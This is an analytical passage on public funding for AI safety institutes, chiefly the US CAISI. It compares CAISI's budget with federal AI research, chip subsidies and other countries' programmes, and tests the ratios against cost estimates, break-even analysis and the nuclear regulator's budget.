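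In fiscal 2027, the annual CHIPS appropriation falls to $0.55 billion and the tax credit rises to $9.47 billion. If federal AI research stays at its 2025 level, the middle-case ratio would be 1,010 with a $10 million budget for CAISI and 374 with the $27 million the President requested. CAISI's budget is therefore likely to affect the 2027 ratio more than anything Congress does on the industrial side.

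Some 2027 figures can be compared at the same stage, as budget requests. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) puts the request for AI supercomputers at $1.2 billion, 44 times CAISI's $27 million. The House Science Committee puts the National Science Foundation's request for AI research at $655.2 million, 24 times CAISI's figure. Each ratio covers only one AI programme and will rise as more are added.

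### Five governments compared

The formula works without exchange rates because both amounts in each ratio are in the same currency. The headline ratio in the table is the full announced total divided by one year of safety funding, which is how people usually make the comparison.

| Government | Headline ratio | Converted ratio | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50,000 (Stargate) | 419 for research, 1,082 with 59% of chip support | Falls |
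| United Kingdom | 30 | 7.3 | Falls |
| European Union | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated | Falls |
| India | 2,535 | 506 | Falls |
| Canada | 240 | 47 | Falls |

The two EU cells are empty because the AI Office has no separate safety budget to divide by. Whatever safety budget one chose for the EU, the ratio would still fall by a factor of between 200 and 1,000, because InvestAI's €200 billion shrinks to between €0.2 billion and €1 billion a year of EU money.

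India's safety figure is a budget line for a programme, not the budget of an institute. Counting every public component as a grant overstates the UK, Indian and Canadian ratios, while leaving out tax breaks understates them.

The converted ratios can't be used to rank the countries because they cover different spending. The US ratio of 419 counts all federal AI research, while the UK ratio of 7.3 counts one announced package and leaves out the AI research that universities were already doing with public money. Comparing single programmes is fairer. The Genesis Mission over three years gives the US a ratio of 167, compared with 7.3 for the UK's package and 47 for Canada's. However, Genesis includes no money for CAISI, whereas the British and Canadian packages were partly meant to set up or fund their own safety institutes.

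Part of the difference between the US and the UK comes from the size of the institutes. UK AISI's £60 million is about $81 million at $1.35 to the pound. If CAISI had that much, the American research ratio would be 52.

Whether converting to an equivalent basis narrows or widens the gap also depends on the headline figures used. Every ratio in the table falls, mainly because the US total is private and the others cover several years. But the Genesis Mission's $5 billion is 500 times CAISI's $10 million, and adding the rest of federal AI research and 59 percent of chip support would raise that ratio to at least 1,082.

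### Stanford's count of contracts and grants

Federal award records provide a check on the research total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) searched US federal data for AI-related grants, contracts and "other transaction agreements", a flexible kind of contract common in defence research. It found about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. Because CAISI's budget covers a single year, the closer comparison is with 2024, when the government committed $5.05 billion in grants, $0.69 billion in contracts and $0.12 billion in other agreements. The total, $5.86 billion, is 586 times CAISI's budget.

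Stanford HAI similarly compares mismatched periods, setting the twelve-year total of public spending against a single year of US private AI investment, $285.9 billion in 2025. That private investment is 14 times as large as the twelve-year total and 49 times as large as public spending in 2024 alone.

NITRD's total for 2024 was $3.91 billion, so Stanford's is 50 percent higher. The two totals differ most for the National Science Foundation. The Stanford columns below come from each agency's share of 2024 awards. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

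| Funder, 2024 | Stanford HAI | NITRD |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| Health and Human Services | 2.10 | 1.50 |
| Defense Department | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Energy Department | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Stanford's figures for the science foundation, the health department and the Energy Department include only grants. The first two differences probably arise because Stanford counts all the money committed to any award that includes AI activity, whereas the agencies that report to NITRD estimate the AI portion. A biology grant that uses machine learning for one task could therefore count in full in Stanford's total. The difference runs in the opposite direction for the Energy Department, probably because much of its research happens in its own national laboratories, whose staff and machines don't depend on new grants.

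Stanford's count also includes AI that agencies buy to use. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs are the second and third largest buyers through contracts, and that spending may not be research. The count clearly leaves out chip subsidies, since Intel's November 2024 award alone was $7.9 billion, more than Stanford's total for the year. It also excludes tax credits and loans.

Stanford's European figures are weaker. They cover contracts but not grants, because European countries don't publish grant data consistently, and many of the contracts are umbrella agreements that state a maximum rather than what a government spent. For the UK, Stanford finds $454 million of AI contracts in 2024, about five times UK AISI's 2025/26 budget. That ratio is lower than the 7.3 from the Spending Review, but the two cover almost entirely different money. Stanford's figure is mostly services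 the government buys, while the Spending Review's is mostly computers and investments it has yet to pay for. Stanford has no comparable series for India or Canada.

### What the other two series leave out

NITRD counts only research and development, so it omits chip factories, tax credits, loans and the AI software that agencies buy. Its budget tables also have no row for IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, even though IARPA takes part in the programme. The National Security Agency isn't among the defence offices whose budgets NITRD says it includes. Including both agencies would raise the research ratio by an unknown amount.

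Even with these gaps, NITRD is the best published series to compare with CAISI, because it reports one year at a time, states the budget stage and covers only public money.

The OECD's Quantifying Industrial Strategies project uses a method closer to the formula. It collects grants, tax breaks and financial support such as loans in a common format, so a country that prefers tax credits doesn't look less generous than one that prefers grants. Its first results can't confirm any of the converted ratios because they cover 2019 to 2021, before any of the five governments' current AI programmes, and nine countries that include the UK and Canada but not the US or India. The method would suit a future comparison if governments reported AI separately from other industrial spending.

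## Does the size of the gap show that safety is underfunded?

Writers often treat a large gap as evidence that a government spends too little. An article in Lawfare, a US law and policy publication, makes this argument about the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power. The article cites an estimate that the private sector invests roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar allocated to NAIRR. It calls parity "unrealistic and unnecessary" but says the scale of the gap "suggests an underinvestment" in basic research.

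If parity isn't the goal, the argument needs some other target ratio, and the article doesn't give one. The argument about AI safety funding has the same problem. Testing a model takes researchers and some computing time, while a data centre takes land, chips and a power supply, so there is no reason to expect the two to cost similar amounts. If Congress ended all support for chip factories, the middle-case US ratio would fall from 1,082 to 419 without enabling CAISI to test any more models.

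### The case for the ratio

The ratio can't show that CAISI needs more money, but it is better evidence about priorities. Doubling CAISI's $10 million budget would take 0.24 percent of the roughly $4.2 billion that federal agencies spend on AI research, so the government would find it hard to claim that it can't afford the increase.

The ratio also matters if a safety institute's work grows with the industry, because more investment produces more models, and people use them in more places where something can go wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that investment in safety research must "keep pace with commercially driven growth in system capabilities". Capabilities may grow faster or slower than spending.

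### What CAISI's tasks would cost

IFP estimated CAISI's needs without using a ratio. It listed the tasks the Trump administration had given CAISI, mostly in its 2025 AI Action Plan, and estimated the cost of each group.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and testing models | $13.7 million |
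| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about $32 million |
| Total | $84 million |

The four groups of tasks cost $52.0 million. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for everyone and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, or about $350,000 a person. If the $52.0 million were all for staff, it would pay for about 148 people. IFP then added the other costs as proportions:

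1. One support worker for every six to ten technical staff raises the total to $57.2–60.7 million.
2. Another 10 percent for overheads raises it to $62.9–66.7 million.
3. Contracts and grants at 10 percent of that sum, and computing at 8 percent, raise it to $74.2–78.7 million.

That is $5–10 million short of IFP's total, so IFP's calculation must include something else, perhaps leadership posts. IFP says in one place that CAISI needs "at least" $84 million and in another that it needs "up to" that amount.

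Most of the other costs are percentages of staff costs, so the estimate is sensitive to pay. If each person cost 19 percent more, the total would be $100 million. IFP acknowledges that its flat salary is too low for senior technical staff and too high for administrators. The computing estimate, only $5–6 million a year, is another weak point. If computing were 30 percent of the base instead of 8 percent, the total would also be about $100 million.

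Representative Obernolte told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needs "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. He gave no breakdown, so his figure is a weak check on IFP's. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, which suggests IFP's pay assumption may be low.

The $84 million figure also depends on which tasks it covers. The AI Action Plan recommends these tasks but doesn't legally require them. IFP's $26 million version of CAISI drops many of the secondary tasks and would run only basic evaluations.

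If CAISI received the full $84 million that IFP thinks it needs, federal AI research spending would still be 50 times its budget. A ratio that large therefore doesn't by itself show that the institute is underfunded.

IFP's figures also suggest that CAISI's costs would grow more slowly than the industry. IFP expects most tests to last many years before they need major updates, so most of the cost of building them comes at the start. But running them costs more as companies release more models. If the number of models doubled, and the $13.7 million for monitoring and testing doubled along with its share of the other costs, the total would rise by 26 percent to $106 million. If federal AI research also doubled, the ratio would rise from 50 to 79, even though CAISI would be as well funded for its work as before.

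That calculation may be too optimistic, because better models can make a test too easy long before its next update is due. IFP also says that many more staff could usefully work on detecting hidden backdoors and on resistance to attacks, since nobody yet knows how to test for these reliably. If such work grows faster than the number of models, even a constant ratio would leave CAISI short.

### Are the tasks worth the money?

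IFP's estimate gives the price of CAISI's tasks but not their value. Break-even analysis tackles that question by calculating how much harm a programme would have to prevent to cover its cost:

required reduction in risk = annual cost ÷ expected annual loss

In March 2026, RAND, a US policy research organisation, published a break-even analysis of a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness, safety and security. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the analysis covers a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. RAND used similar reasoning in an October 2025 report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

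The table applies the formula to two cases. One is the extra $74 million a year needed to raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million. The other is a hypothetical national research programme that costs $10 billion over ten years.

| Expected loss from AI incidents | Example | Reduction needed for $74 million a year | Reduction needed for $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year | One $10 billion incident per century | 74% | Can't break even |
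| $1 billion a year | One $10 billion incident per decade | 7.4% | 100% |
| $10 billion a year | One $100 billion incident per decade | 0.74% | 10% |

The size of such losses is uncertain. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites Jackson's earlier work with David Frelinger on plausible AI incidents, whose costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more. The reduction in risk is even harder to estimate. CAISI's agreements with AI companies are voluntary, and a test prevents harm only if a company or the government acts on the result.

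Industrial spending can affect the expected loss even though it doesn't appear in the formula. Jackson argues that countries should judge AI by the benefits left after subtracting the losses from accidents and misuse. If wider use of AI causes more incidents, each improvement in safety prevents more damage. In that case, a growing industry strengthens the argument for a larger safety budget.

The economist Charles Jones reaches a far larger sum in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent is justified even if future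 generations' welfare is given no weight.

Jones doesn't think catastrophe is almost inevitable, but Stanford's business school, where he works, quotes him as saying that a 1 percent probability is enough to justify "economically large and meaningful" action (Stanford GSB, 2026). In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

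One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, slightly more than all US private investment in AI in 2025. By that benchmark, safety would be underfunded even at a gap ratio of 1. But the money would have to cover every way of reducing the risk, of which testing models is a small part. The 5 percent figure also holds only if the spending removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the same calculation would justify 0.5 percent.

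### Research that companies have too little reason to fund

Companies may also underfund safety research because competitors can use the results without paying. Suppose a project costs one company $10 million, saves it $6 million and saves its competitors $30 million. The company would lose $4 million, so it has no financial reason to fund the project, although the total benefit is $36 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such spillovers and high upfront costs are probably leading to too little exploratory safety research.

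Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar case for federal funding of AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems behave as intended. ARI says philanthropists have tried to fill the gap but have limited funds. This argument holds whatever the ratio of AI investment to safety spending, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. It also applies to some research on making AI more capable, since competitors can copy those results too.

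Another approach is to ask what the next few million dollars would achieve. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts score areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security research. The experts rated each area from 1 to 5 on its importance and on whether $10 million could produce significant progress. Funding all 105 areas at that level would cost $1.05 billion, but the survey was meant to find the areas where money would do the most good. Respondents mostly rated areas they knew, so some scores may rest on a few people who favour their own field.

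### How the US funds its nuclear regulator

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, warned Congress in 2023 that a major AI accident could cost the US its lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents set back acceptance of nuclear power. The nuclear industry has a well-funded regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects US reactors and had a budget of about $944 million in fiscal 2025. The Energy Department's nuclear energy office, which funds reactor research, had about $1.7 billion, or 1.8 times as much. Federal AI research funding is 419 times CAISI's budget.

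The comparison changes if only taxpayers' money counts, because companies with NRC licences pay most of the agency's budget through fees. If fees covered 85 percent, the net public cost would be about $142 million and the ratio would be 12. The NRC would have the same number of inspectors whether fees or taxes paid for them, so the full $944 million is the better measure of how much oversight the industry gets.

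US nuclear reactors generate roughly 780 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, their sales come to $31 billion, or 33 times the NRC's budget. US private investment in AI in 2025 was about 28,600 times CAISI's budget, although investment and sales are different measures.

To match the NRC's ratio of 1.8, CAISI would need about $2.3 billion a year, 28 times IFP's estimate. Much of that difference comes from the law. Nobody can run a commercial reactor in the US without an NRC licence, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, but an AI company can release a model that CAISI has never tested. If Congress required a licence for advanced models, CAISI would need far more than $84 million. The nuclear ratio still wouldn't give the right amount, partly because it assumes that Congress funds the NRC at the right level, which is disputed.

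### One fighter jet, or a rounding error

IFP compares its $84 million figure for CAISI with the price of one F-35A fighter jet. The comparison makes the sum easy to picture and suggests that the US could afford it. But the government buys a jet once, while CAISI would need the money every year. If the jet lasts 30 years, its purchase price is equivalent to $4.6 million a year at a 3.5 percent discount rate, so $84 million a year would cover the annualized purchase cost of about 18 jets. If each jet also cost $7 million a year to fly and maintain, the same budget would cover about seven.

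IFP also describes the sum as a little under one hour of the Defense Department's budget, which it puts at $831 billion a year. This comparison matches time periods better, because both figures are annual. However, almost any civilian programme looks small beside the defence budget, whether or not it is worth funding.

Using a share of the national budget has a similar problem, because testing a model doesn't cost proportionally more in a country with a larger budget. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to AI evaluation as the UK. UK AISI's budget is £66 million, or about $89 million, so IFP's figure implies that the US national budget is 9.5 times the UK's. US federal spending is about $7 trillion, closer to four times total UK public spending, which would give roughly $340 million. IFP doesn't state which totals it used.

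*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article on the Australian commentary site Pearls and Irritations, calls A$100 million a year for Australia's new safety institute "a rounding error" against a A$735 billion budget. The same could be said of any programme that size, and 7,350 of them would use up the whole budget. The phrase also obscures an increase of about thirteenfold, since the institute is due to receive A$30 million over four years, or A$7.5 million a year.

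The article's economic argument is closer to a break-even test. It cites estimates that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to Australia's economy by 2030. A$100 million is less than 0.1 percent of that, so the institute would pay for itself if it protected or created a thousandth of the gain. The article cites the UK institute's early access to new models as evidence of what more funding can achieve, but doesn't estimate how much of the A$115 billion depends on a well-funded institute.
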